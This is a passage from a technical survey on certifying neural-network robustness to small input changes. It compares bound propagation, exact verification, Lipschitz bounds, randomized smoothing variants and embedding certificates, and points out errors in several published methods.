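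In a larger network the program repeats this step. It picks a unit whose sign is undecided, splits the problem in two and computes new bounds for each half. It stops when every branch has a positive margin or when it finds a real counterexample. With 300 undecided units there could be 2³⁰⁰ branches. Good bounds let the program close most of them early, so the fastest exact programs use linear bound propagation inside the search.

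Splitting also gets past the barrier that Salman and colleagues measured for relaxations without branching.

### Turning a test into a radius

Bound propagation and exact search both test one ball at a time, so a program has to repeat the test on balls of different sizes to find a radius.

Interval bounds make it easy to find the largest radius that passes. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so as the ball grows, the ranges can only widen and the certified margin can only fall. The simplest method is bisection, which keeps one radius that passes and one that fails, tests the radius halfway between them, and uses it to replace whichever end gave the same result. At x = 0.25 in the first network, the interval bound on the margin is 0.5 at a radius of 0.5 and −0.5 at 0.75, so the certified radius lies between the two. If the search starts with a range of width 1, ten tests narrow it to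 less than 0.001. The program should report the lower end, because that radius has passed.

*Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) uses Brent's method, which speeds up bisection by fitting a line or curve through earlier results. In the example, a straight line through the two results gives the answer, 0.625, immediately. On the paper's image networks, the method usually needed 2 to 4 iterations, few enough to run during training.

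Some bounds don't always decrease as the ball grows. Bisection may then return a smaller radius than necessary, but the result is still sound because every passing test covers the whole ball.

### Root-finding in the feature domain

With several features, the boundary is a curve or surface, and finding one point on it does not give the distance to the nearest one. Kao, Ko and Lu (2020) face this problem in *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation*, where the classifier's encoder compresses each image to a few features between 0 and 1.

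They replace the head with a smooth polynomial. For a single feature t and a head f, the Bernstein polynomial of degree n is

B(t) = Σₖ f(k/n) · C(n, k) · tᵏ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k runs from 0 to n and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. It evaluates the head at evenly spaced points and blends the results. With n = 1, it is simply the straight line between f(0) and f(1). The number of points grows exponentially with the number of features, which is why the encoder has to compress so heavily. In the main experiments, five features and n = 1 required the head's scores at 32 points.

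A solver then starts at the image's feature vector and searches for a point where the top two classes each have probability 0.5 and the other classes in the equations have probability 0. The reported radius is the distance to that point. On CIFAR-10, this took 6.48 seconds per image, compared with 15 seconds for randomized smoothing. Accuracy on unaltered images was 87.4%.

The reported distance is not a proved radius, even in feature space. If the solver reaches the boundary, the distance is only an upper bound on the feature-space radius, like the distance from a successful attack. In the first toy network, for example, Newton's method, a standard root-finder, follows the slope at x = 0.25 straight to the boundary at 2 and returns a distance of 1.75, almost twice the true radius of 0.917.

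Kao and colleagues compute probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives exactly 0, so the solver can only minimise the remaining error in the equations. They also acknowledge that the system is singular, which can make the solution inaccurate.

Converting a feature-space distance to an input distance adds another gap. Kao and colleagues divide each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector. An encoder made only of such layers would have Lipschitz constant 1, so a feature-space radius would also hold for inputs. But their main encoder is a residual network, with skip connections that add a block's input to its output. If the block has constant 1, the sum can have constant 2, and ten such blocks in a row allow a constant of 1,024. Kao and colleagues acknowledge this error in their appendix but don't correct the reported radii for it.

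In the paper's one empirical check, the curve of certified accuracy lies below the accuracy that remained under projected gradient descent. This is encouraging, but the check compares totals over many images and doesn't show that each image's radius is valid. The method is better described as estimating the distance to the boundary.

### Exact against bounded constants

Measuring how loose a Lipschitz bound is requires the exact constant. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) computes it for networks with 60 or 70 hidden units. The local Lipschitz constant of a score is the largest size of its gradient in the neighbourhood. Each ReLU either passes the gradient on or blocks it, and the paper's method, LipMIP, represents that choice with a variable that must be 0 or 1. A mixed-integer solver then optimises over these whole-number variables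 and the continuous ones together. LipLP, a variant that needs less computation, allows values between 0 and 1 and so gives an upper bound.

The experiments used networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, tested in l-infinity balls of size 0.1, and networks trained on synthetic data, tested over the whole unit cube. The errors below show how far the estimates exceed the exact constant on average.

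| Method | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, synthetic | Time, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 213% | under 0.001 s | 997% | under 0.001 s |
| LipSDP, a global semidefinite bound | 114% | 20.6 s | 39% | 2.7 s |
| FastLip, a local bound | 63% | 0.002 s | 388% | 0.001 s |
| LipLP | 39% | 0.23 s | 362% | 0.03 s |
| LipMIP, exact | 0% | 69 s | 0% | 39 s |

An error of 213% means the bound is 3.13 times the true constant, so the certified radius could be 3.13 times as large. On the synthetic networks the factor is about 11. The product also includes a factor for converting l2 norms to l-infinity, so multiplying layers accounts for only part of the gap.

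More computation did not always help. On the digit networks, FastLip was more accurate than LipSDP and about 10,000 times faster. LipSDP was probably less accurate because it ignores local information, which is useful when the ball is small. Over the whole cube, there was little local information to use, and LipSDP had by far the smallest error of the upper bounds.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and Jordan and Dimakis did not expect LipMIP to scale to large image classifiers. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a good approximation of the constant for l1 or l-infinity. In the worst case, the approximation must be off by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description, though a method can still do well on particular networks.

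### An exact distance without a neural network

Nearest-prototype classifiers show the same progression with simpler geometry. They store a few example points, called prototypes, for each class and give an input the label of the closest one. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) compares three certificates for them.

Let a be the distance from the input to the nearest prototype of the correct class, and b the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Moving the input by a distance r can increase a and reduce b by at most r each, so the label cannot change if the input moves by less than (b − a)/2. This bound is the margin, b − a, divided by its Lipschitz constant, 2.

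For l2 distance there is a better formula. The points equally far from two prototypes form a flat surface, and the distance from the input to that surface is (b² − a²)/(2D), where D is the distance between the prototypes. This equals the first certificate multiplied by (a + b)/D, which is at least 1 by the triangle inequality. The certified radius is the smallest such distance over all prototypes of other classes, and computing it takes about as many operations as the first formula.

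Computing the exact radius requires optimisation when the correct class has several prototypes, because an altered input changes label only if it is closer to a wrong prototype than to every correct one. For l2 distances, finding the nearest such input means solving a quadratic program, a standard convex problem, for each wrong prototype.

If the input is at (0, 0), the correct prototypes are at (0, 3) and (0, −3), and a wrong one is at (4, 0), the first formula gives a radius of (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 and the second gives (16 − 9)/(2 × 5) = 0.7. The exact radius is 0.875, because the nearest point on either flat surface is closer to the other correct prototype than to the wrong one, and so is still classified correctly.

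Voráček and Hein found that the second formula is often exact in practice. A simple check can confirm this for a given input, which makes solving the quadratic programs unnecessary. Restricting pixel values to between 0 and 1 can enlarge the radius further, since it rules out some boundary points.

This convenience is lost if the classifier uses l-infinity distance to choose the nearest prototype, because exact certification then becomes NP-hard. Prototype classifiers based on raw pixel distances are also not competitive on CIFAR-10, although they achieved better l2 guarantees on handwritten digits than the neural networks in the 2022 comparison.

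### How large a network can exact methods handle?

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives the best current picture. It grew from 8 teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 11 in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results.

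Each question gives a network, a set of permitted inputs, a property such as an unchanged label, and a time limit. A program must prove the property or find a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

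Comparing the winner with SuperSimple, a baseline program that does no branching, helps show what branching adds. SuperSimple runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the property. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Part of this difference is due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

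| Benchmark | Parameters | Questions | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 54 | 139 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 161 | 418 | 100% |
| Malware classification | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 | 120 | 121 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 0 | 127 | 80% |
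| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 0 | 139 | 88.5% |

The zeros for the two residual-network benchmarks are largely due to the organisers removing images that CROWN alone could certify. In the other rows, which are a fairer comparison, branching more than doubled the number of proofs for the aircraft and sentence networks but added only one for malware, where linear bounds were already good enough.

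Exact methods have also become much faster on the aircraft networks, which have 5 inputs and 300 hidden units. Reluplex could take hours on networks of this size. In 2026 three programs settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question, and α,β-CROWN completed many of the proofs in about two seconds.

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but some of those questions allowed changes to only a single pixel. It settled just 61.5% of the questions about small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, where every pixel could change by 1/255. (Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. That benchmark excludes images with known counterexamples, so it is poorly suited to catching false proofs, and ACT received penalties for ten answers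 elsewhere.)

These results don't directly give the increase in radius, because each run tests a single perturbation size, chosen in advance. Finding a radius by bisection would require several runs per image.

Time limits can also distort comparisons between classifiers. Ladner and colleagues report tests of two CIFAR-10 networks trained for certification at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The narrower network had 66.0% certified accuracy and 6.6% timeouts, and the wider one had 60.3% and 14.3%. If every unresolved image were in fact robust, the wider network would have the higher accuracy, 74.6% against 72.6%. Its lower certified accuracy may therefore reflect harder proofs rather than weaker robustness.

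### Why training can make a loose bound tighter

Suppose a score depends on a positive input x through two active units, one contributing 5x and the other −4x. The score rises by 1 when x rises by 1, but interval propagation treats the two contributions as independent and so allows for a change of 9. A network with a single unit contributing x computes the same score for positive x, and its interval bound is exact.

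Ordinary training does not favor the second network, because both make the same predictions. Certified training computes its loss from the worst scores that the bound allows, so the unnecessary cancellation raises the loss and training tends to remove it. Certified training can also push units away from their switching points, so that fewer of them might switch inside the ball. This explains how a crude bound can become fairly accurate on a network trained with it, as Tsuzuku and colleagues found for the product of layer norms.

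Other measurements fit this account. Jordan and Dimakis found that the error of Lipschitz bounds grew during ordinary training of a network on synthetic data. Among the networks trained for certification in the VNN-COMP study, verification timed out on 1.3% of images for the narrower CIFAR-10 network trained for a radius of 8/255, compared with 6.6% at 2/255. The 8/255 network misclassified many more images, which need no proof, but the difference remains when timeouts are counted as a share of correctly classified images (2.3% against 7.9%).

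This training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The network trained for a radius of 8/255 classified 57.2% of them correctly, and the one trained for 2/255 classified 83.5%. Some useful functions rely on cancellation between units, and a network trained to avoid cancellation may represent them less well. Training every image for the same radius lowers accuracy further, because some images lie too close to another class to reach that radius.

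Nurlanov and colleagues reduce this cost by training each image at its own current certified radius. If M(w, ε) is the certified margin for a weight w and ball size ε, the radius r is where M equals zero. Differentiating that condition gives

dr/dw = (∂M/∂w) / |∂M/∂ε|,

with both derivatives taken at ε = r. A small change in the weight that raises the margin at the edge of the certified ball therefore also enlarges the ball. On CIFAR-10, at 75% accuracy on unaltered images, the average certified radius was 18% of the largest radius considered, compared with 9% for training with a shared radius. Both figures come from interval bounds, so some of the improvement may be a tighter certificate and not a larger true radius.

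## How do formulas and numerical certificates compare under randomized smoothing?

The main formula for randomized smoothing is already tight, so numerical methods can enlarge the certified radius only by using more information than the formula does. Getting this information usually requires running the network on more noisy copies of the input, and sampling error can cancel the gain.

### The Gaussian certificate

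Gaussian smoothing makes noisy copies of an input by adding noise with standard deviation σ to every value. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the original network, called the base classifier, gives most often to these copies. Suppose the base classifier gives label A to 80% of the noisy copies of x. A certificate must bound how far that share can fall when an attacker moves x by a distance r.

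Moving x by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If t is a point's displacement from x in the direction of the move, the move multiplies the probability density at that point by exp(tr/σ² − r²/(2σ²)), which increases with t. The share of A therefore falls most if A covers the points with the smallest t, so the worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move.

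Only the noise along that one direction now matters, and it is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. If A has a share p_A, the flat boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and after the move the share of A is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

By the same argument, a rival with share p_B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Label A stays ahead of every rival as long as r is smaller than

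R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_B is the share of the strongest rival. This is the certificate of Cohen and colleagues. With p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2, it gives 0.84σ. If many rivals divide the remaining 20% and the strongest has only 5%, the radius rises to 1.24σ.

The certificate is tight because there is a classifier with this flat boundary and the same shares. A linear classifier is one example. Smoothing leaves its labels unchanged, and the formula gives its true radius. In the earlier linear example, the boundary was 2.4 away. With σ = 1, the noisy input keeps its label with probability Φ(2.4) = 0.992, and applying Φ⁻¹ to this probability recovers the distance of 2.4.

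When a boundary is curved, the certificate is smaller than the best radius that smoothing could provide. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses boundaries shaped like cones or like two planes that meet, and shows that this gap grows with the curvature and the number of dimensions.

### Two looser formulas

Two earlier certificates use the same noise and the same shares. Lecuyer and colleagues (2019) started from differential privacy, a theory developed to limit what a published statistic can reveal about one person. Its inequalities limit how much the probability of any event can change when the input moves. In the notation of Cohen and colleagues, the resulting radius is the largest value of

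σβ / √(2 ln[1.25(1 + e^β) / (p_A − e^(2β) p_B)])

for β between 0 and the smaller of 1 and ½ ln(p_A/p_B).

Li and colleagues (2018) used Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. Their radius is the largest value, over positive α, of

σ √(−(2/α) ln[1 − p_A − p_B + 2M]), with M = (½(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)).

(Cohen and colleagues print the outer exponent as 1 − α. That must be a misprint, because it would give radii above the tight one.)

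| Certificate | Radius at p_A = 0.8, p_B = 0.2 | Search needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 0.24σ | Over β, best near 0.61 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.67σ | Over α, best near 1.5 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.84σ | None |

Under randomized smoothing, the formula that needs no search gives the largest radius, because Cohen and colleagues derived it by solving for the worst case. Optimising β or α finds the best inequality of a given type, but no inequality of either type matches the worst case exactly.

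### Averaged scores

Many networks give each class a score between 0 and 1, and smoothing can average those scores instead of counting votes. The same theory covers both, since a vote is a score that is always 0 or 1.

Let s(x) be the average score of a class over noisy copies of x. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves that Φ⁻¹(s(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. The proof has three steps:

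1. The slope of s in a given direction equals the average of t times the score, divided by σ², where t is the noise component in that direction.
2. Among all base classifiers with the same average s, this slope is largest when the score is 1 wherever t is large and 0 elsewhere. That is the flat boundary again, and the slope is then φ(Φ⁻¹(s))/σ, where φ is the Gaussian bell curve.
3. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at s is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(s)). By the chain rule, the two slopes multiply, the bell curve cancels and 1/σ remains.

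The Gaussian certificate is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, like the formulas for ordinary networks. The margin, Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), changes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance because each term changes by at most 1/σ. The lemma behind the 1/σ bound applies to any quantity between 0 and 1, and Xia and colleagues use it for the similarity between feature vectors.

Applying Φ⁻¹ to the average score before computing the Lipschitz bound gives a larger radius than bounding the average score directly. The standard normal density is at most 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, so the average score has Lipschitz constant at most 0.399/σ. If the average score is 0.8 and the label is safe while it stays above 0.5, the direct bound gives a radius of 0.3/(0.399/σ) ≈ 0.75σ, and the inverse-normal bound gives 0.84σ.

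The plain bound is smaller because it uses the steepest possible slope all the way down to 0.5, although the average can be that steep only where it equals 0.5. The difference grows as predictions become more confident. At an average of 0.99, the plain bound gives 1.23σ and the inverse-normal bound gives 2.33σ. As the average approaches 1, the plain bound approaches its maximum of about 1.25σ, while the inverse-normal bound grows without limit.

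Averaged scores are also useful in training. A count of votes changes in jumps as the network's weights change, so it has no useful gradient. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) averages the scores instead, which lets it train the network directly for a larger certified radius. On ImageNet, it took 39% less time than adversarial training, which attacks the network at every step, and achieved a larger average certified radius.

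### The ceiling from sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate is calculated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. They then draw 100,000 new copies, count how many receive that label, and calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. They set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, so the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The procedure abstains if the bound is one half or less.

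Sampling error reduces the radius only slightly when a moderate share of the copies receives label A. If 80,000 of the 100,000 copies do, the confidence bound is about 0.796 and the radius is 0.83σ instead of 0.84σ.

Sampling reduces the certified radius much more when the copies agree. If all n copies receive the same label, the true share might still be slightly below 1. With error probability α, the lower bound on that share is α^(1/n), and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). This is the largest radius the procedure can certify for any input, even if the base classifier gives the same label everywhere and the true radius is infinite.

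| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest certified radius at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Taking ten times as many samples raises the ceiling on the certified radius from 3.81σ to only 4.35σ. Increasing the noise level σ raises the ceiling proportionally, but the base classifier then makes more mistakes.

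The ceiling is visible in published graphs, where certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows and then drops suddenly to zero. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the drop comes at a radius of about 0.95. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, found that many ImageNet images had a certified radius at that value.

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a certificate requires far fewer noisy copies of the image, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The prediction is an estimate of the smoothed classifier's answer, so the procedure abstains when the vote is close. On ordinary ImageNet images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change the smoothed classifier's label, but may be able to cause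 an abstention by bringing the vote close to a tie.

### Using the distribution of scores

The average score under noise does not show how much the scores vary. An average of 0.8 could mean that every noisy copy scores 0.8, or that 80% of them score 1 and the rest score 0. The inverse-normal bound must hold in the second case too, so it gives a radius of 0.84σ. If every noisy copy were known to score exactly 0.8, the radius would be unlimited. Gaussian noise can reach every point, so the base classifier would have to score 0.8 almost everywhere, and moving the input could not change the average.

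Kumar and colleagues turn this observation into a numerical certificate. They choose score levels s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ and estimate, for each level, the share pⱼ of noisy copies that score at least sⱼ. Each share is itself a vote, so the Gaussian argument limits how far it can fall. Adding the levels back together gives a lower bound on the average score after a move of length r:

s₁ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ) + Σⱼ₌₂ⁿ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − r/σ).

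The bound falls steadily as r increases, so bisection finds the radius at which it reaches 0.5.

Suppose 80% of the copies score 0.9 and the other 20% score 0.4. The average is again 0.8. Every copy scores at least 0.4, and 80% score 0.5 more than that, so the bound is 0.4 + 0.5Φ(0.84 − r/σ). It falls to 0.5 when Φ(0.84 − r/σ) = 0.2, at r = 1.68σ, which is twice the radius certified from the average alone.

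Sampling error reduces this gain. To cover all levels at once, Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which allows the same error at every level, about 0.006 for 100,000 copies. For the constant score of 0.8, the lower bound on the share of copies that score at least 0.8 is then 0.994 instead of 1, and the radius falls from unlimited to about 2.2σ, still far more than 0.84σ. Fixing one level in advance and using the unanimous-vote bound would give about 3.5σ, because that bound is much tighter for shares near 1.

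On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues report significantly higher certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 than with a certificate based on the average score alone. This comparison does not show an advantage over Cohen and colleagues' vote-based method, because a classifier that averages scores may choose a different label from one that counts votes.

Votes can certify a larger radius when a label wins consistently but with a low score. If 95% of the copies favour label A, its vote certificate is 1.64σ, even if the network has little confidence in its prediction for any copy. Kumar and colleagues found almost no correlation between vote radius and average score. Some images had a radius above 0.9 and a confidence below 0.1.

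### Using the gradient

Measuring how fast the share of A changes near x can also exclude the worst case. The flat boundary gives the steepest possible slope, φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ. If the actual slope is smaller, the base classifier can't have that boundary, and the radius must be larger.

*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) derives the new worst case, in which label A covers a slab between two parallel boundaries, with failures on both sides of x. The known share and slope fix the slab's position, and a numerical solver finds how far x can move before the share of A falls to one half.

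The radius is largest when the slope is zero, because the slab is then centred on x. For a share of 0.8, it extends 1.28σ in each direction. Solving

Φ(1.28 − r/σ) − Φ(−1.28 − r/σ) = 0.5

gives r = 1.27σ. The table gives this best case for three shares.

| Share of label A | Radius from the share alone | Radius if the slope is also known to be zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.80 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ |
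| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |

Even when the slope is zero, all failures can lie in two regions on opposite sides of x, so an attacker who moves towards one region still moves towards about half of them. Because this certificate is also tight, the table gives the largest possible gain from using the slope.

Actual gains were smaller in two-dimensional test data with spiral-shaped classes, where Levine and colleagues found only marginal increases in certified radius for most points. The ordinary certified balls of the two classes already nearly touched in many places, so they had little room to grow.

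Estimating the slope also takes many samples, and more as the number of pixels grows. Levine and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, and even at that size they saw no significant increase until they used 10 million noisy copies per image. With fewer copies, the method can do worse than the ordinary certificate because it must divide the permitted error between two estimates.

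*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) independently derived the same l2 certificate. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues call it first-order because it uses the first derivative, while Levine and colleagues call it second-order because it relies on a limit on curvature. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues calculated that estimating the full gradient directly would take 10 billion noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion of an ImageNet image. The l2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, so they developed an estimator for it that needs fewer copies. With 200,000 copies on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet, certified l2 accuracy improved only marginally.

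The certified radii grew more for other kinds of change. The new certified region extends farther in some directions than in others, and its l2 radius is limited by the worst direction, that of steepest descent. An attacker who may change only the red channel usually can't move in that direction, so the certified radius for such changes grew substantially. The l1 radius, which bounds the sum of the absolute changes, also grew substantially, though smoothing with uniform noise still gave better l1 results.

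In principle, adding further derivatives would close the whole gap. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that all the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed function at one point determine the function everywhere. Their exact values would therefore be enough to compute the exact region where label A keeps more than half the votes. Estimating them all by sampling is unrealistic, because even the first derivative takes many samples.

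*Dipole smoothing*, also by Levine and colleagues, gets similar information with less computation. It tests noisy copies in opposite pairs, x + ε and x − ε. If the classifier fails on both, an attacker cannot move towards both, because they lie on opposite sides of x. The number of copies needed doesn't depend directly on the number of pixels. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method modestly increased certified radii, mostly for images whose radius was small, and especially when it used a million copies. Large radii sometimes shrank, typically by less than 1%, because pairs provide half as many independent samples.

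### Sampling from more than one noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) tests the base classifier under a second noise distribution. The second sample only rules out some of the base classifiers consistent with the first, so the smoothed classifier and its accuracy stay the same.

An idealised example with a CIFAR-10 image shows how large the gain could be. Suppose label A wins 80% of the votes under ordinary noise and every vote when the noise is limited to the shortest 80% of noise vectors, so that all the failures lie outside a ball around x. With 3,072 pixel values, nearly every noise vector is about 55σ long and almost at right angles to any given move, so adding a short move to the noise hardly changes its length. Label A would keep its majority up to a distance of about 8σ, almost ten times the radius certified from the 80% vote share alone.

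However, 100,000 samples of the limited noise could miss a small region of failures inside the ball. Allowing for that possibility reduces the radius to roughly 3σ. Real failures are also unlikely to separate so neatly by distance.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* shows that combining more distributions can in theory enlarge the certified radius and close more of the gap, but its general proof requires a number of distributions that grows exponentially with the dimension. Prior knowledge about the classifier can drastically reduce that number.

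### Better estimates and better base classifiers

A more modest aim is to get a larger radius from the same samples by improving the statistics. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A discards information when several classes divide the remaining votes, which in the example reduced the radius from 1.24σ to 0.84σ. Estimating p_A and p_B separately avoids this but normally requires splitting the permitted error between two confidence bounds.

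Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, proposes bounding the difference between the top two classes jointly instead of bounding each class separately. On CIFAR-10, this reportedly raised certified accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points at radii from 0.5 to 2.0, and by 3.2 points at a radius of 2.5.

The results at larger radii are not credible. At radii from 3.0 to 4.5, separate bounds give zero certified accuracy, as expected beyond the sampling ceiling, but the new method stays at exactly 53.8%. Joint estimation can't remove the ceiling, because even a unanimous vote is consistent with a true vote share slightly below 1. At least some of these certificates are probably unsound, which also casts doubt on the smaller gains.

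For averaged scores, Liang discusses confidence bounds that become narrower when the scores vary little. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard alternative, ignores this variation. For a constant score of 0.8 and 100,000 noisy copies, Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of 0.82σ, while the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance, gives almost 0.84σ. A tighter confidence bound cannot raise the radius above 0.84σ here unless the certificate also uses the distribution of scores.

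Improving the base classifier has produced larger gains. Some recent systems use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. This raises p_A but multiplies the computation. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such system, DensePure, took 52 minutes for one ImageNet image, using only 10,000 copies.

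Their own model learns to give similar features to images with different amounts of noise, and it classifies each noisy copy in a single pass. Compared with earlier diffusion-based methods on ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, while cutting computation by a factor of 85 on average. The certificate still came from Cohen and colleagues' formula. Raising the share of correct votes from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the radius from 0.84σ to 1.28σ, about as much as the gradient could add at best.

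## What can be certified about an embedding instead of a label?

The smoothing certificates for labels need a fixed list of classes, because they count votes or average scores for each class. Some systems have no such list in advance. A speaker-recognition system, for example, adds new users after training by storing the feature vectors (usually called *embeddings* in this use) of a few recordings of each person. Other encoders serve several heads, and their developers may not know which heads other people will attach.

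In these cases it makes sense to certify the embedding itself by proving a bound on how far an input change of limited size can move it. Anyone who later attaches a head can compare that bound with the head's feature-space radius and get a guarantee on labels without certifying the encoder again.

### Center smoothing

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) certifies any output for which one can define a distance, such as an image, an embedding or a box around a face. The smoothed model runs the original model on many noisy copies of the input and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. Unlike an average, this centre barely changes when a few outputs are extreme.

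Suppose an attacker changes the input by a distance ε, and let R be large enough that the ball of radius R around the old centre still contains more than half of the outputs after any such change. The new smallest ball contains at least half of these outputs, so the two balls share a point. The new ball's radius is at most R, because the ball around the old centre was also a candidate. By the triangle inequality, the centre has moved by at most 2R.

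The Gaussian argument for votes determines R, because each noisy output is either inside the ball or outside it. To keep half of the outputs after a change of size σ, the ball must contain Φ(1), or 84%, of them before the change.

Computing the smallest ball exactly is NP-complete for some distances. Kumar and Goldstein therefore centre the ball on the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, usually out of 10,000. This ball needs at most twice the optimal radius, which raises the bound from 2R to 3R. They then find R by running the model on up to a million new noisy copies and measuring how far the outputs lie from the centre. The procedure took one to three minutes per input, and its certificates hold with 99% probability.

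Sampling limits the size of the input change that can be certified, as it did for votes. With 10,000 copies and the paper's usual settings, the share of outputs that the ball must contain reaches 100% at a change of about 2σ, and certification fails beyond that. Using a million copies raises the limit only to about 2.8σ.

The bound can also be loose because it depends on how widely the noise scatters the outputs. Suppose an encoder multiplies each of its 100 inputs by 3. An input change of size σ moves both the embedding and the centre by 3σ. But the noisy embeddings lie about 30σ from the centre, so even the theoretical bound of 2R is about 64σ.

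The results are better for models whose outputs barely respond to noise. For a face detector, with input changes of up to 0.5 and noise half as large as the change, the median certificate guaranteed that the box for the altered image would overlap the original box by at least 80%. (Overlap here means the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together.)

Kumar and Goldstein also compared their method, center smoothing, with a closed-form bound for averaged outputs, using models that reconstruct images. When the input changes by 2σ, the closed-form bound on the change in output is 19.0 for handwritten digits and 37.7 for CIFAR-10. Center smoothing gave smaller bounds at every size of input change they tested. It computes each bound from outputs near one input, while the closed-form bound has to hold for every input.

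### Averaged embeddings and class prototypes

In *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022) use averages and derive a formula for classification. In few-shot learning, a classifier has only a few labelled images of each class, called support examples. It averages their embeddings into a prototype for each class, then gives a new image the label of the nearest prototype.

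Pautov and colleagues scale each embedding to length 1 and let g(x) be its average over noisy copies of x. They prove that g has Lipschitz constant

L = √(2/π) / σ ≈ 0.80/σ,

whatever the encoder and however many features it has. The proof uses the same slope formula as the one for averaged scores, with the noisy embedding in place of the score. Since that embedding has length 1, the slope is at most the average size of the noise in one direction divided by σ², which equals L. The constant is twice the 0.40/σ for scores because a score can change by at most 1, while an embedding of length 1 can flip to its opposite, a distance of 2.

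The distance from the averaged embedding to the boundary between the nearest prototype c₁ and a rival c₂ follows from the earlier formula for nearest-prototype classifiers:

γ = (‖g(x) − c₂‖² − ‖g(x) − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖).

The certified radius in the input is γ/L, or about 1.25σγ.

The published version contains two errors. It squares the norm in the denominator, which does not follow from the preceding step of the proof. This overstates the radius whenever the two prototypes are less than 1 apart. It also uses only the two nearest prototypes, although a more distant prototype can have a closer boundary.

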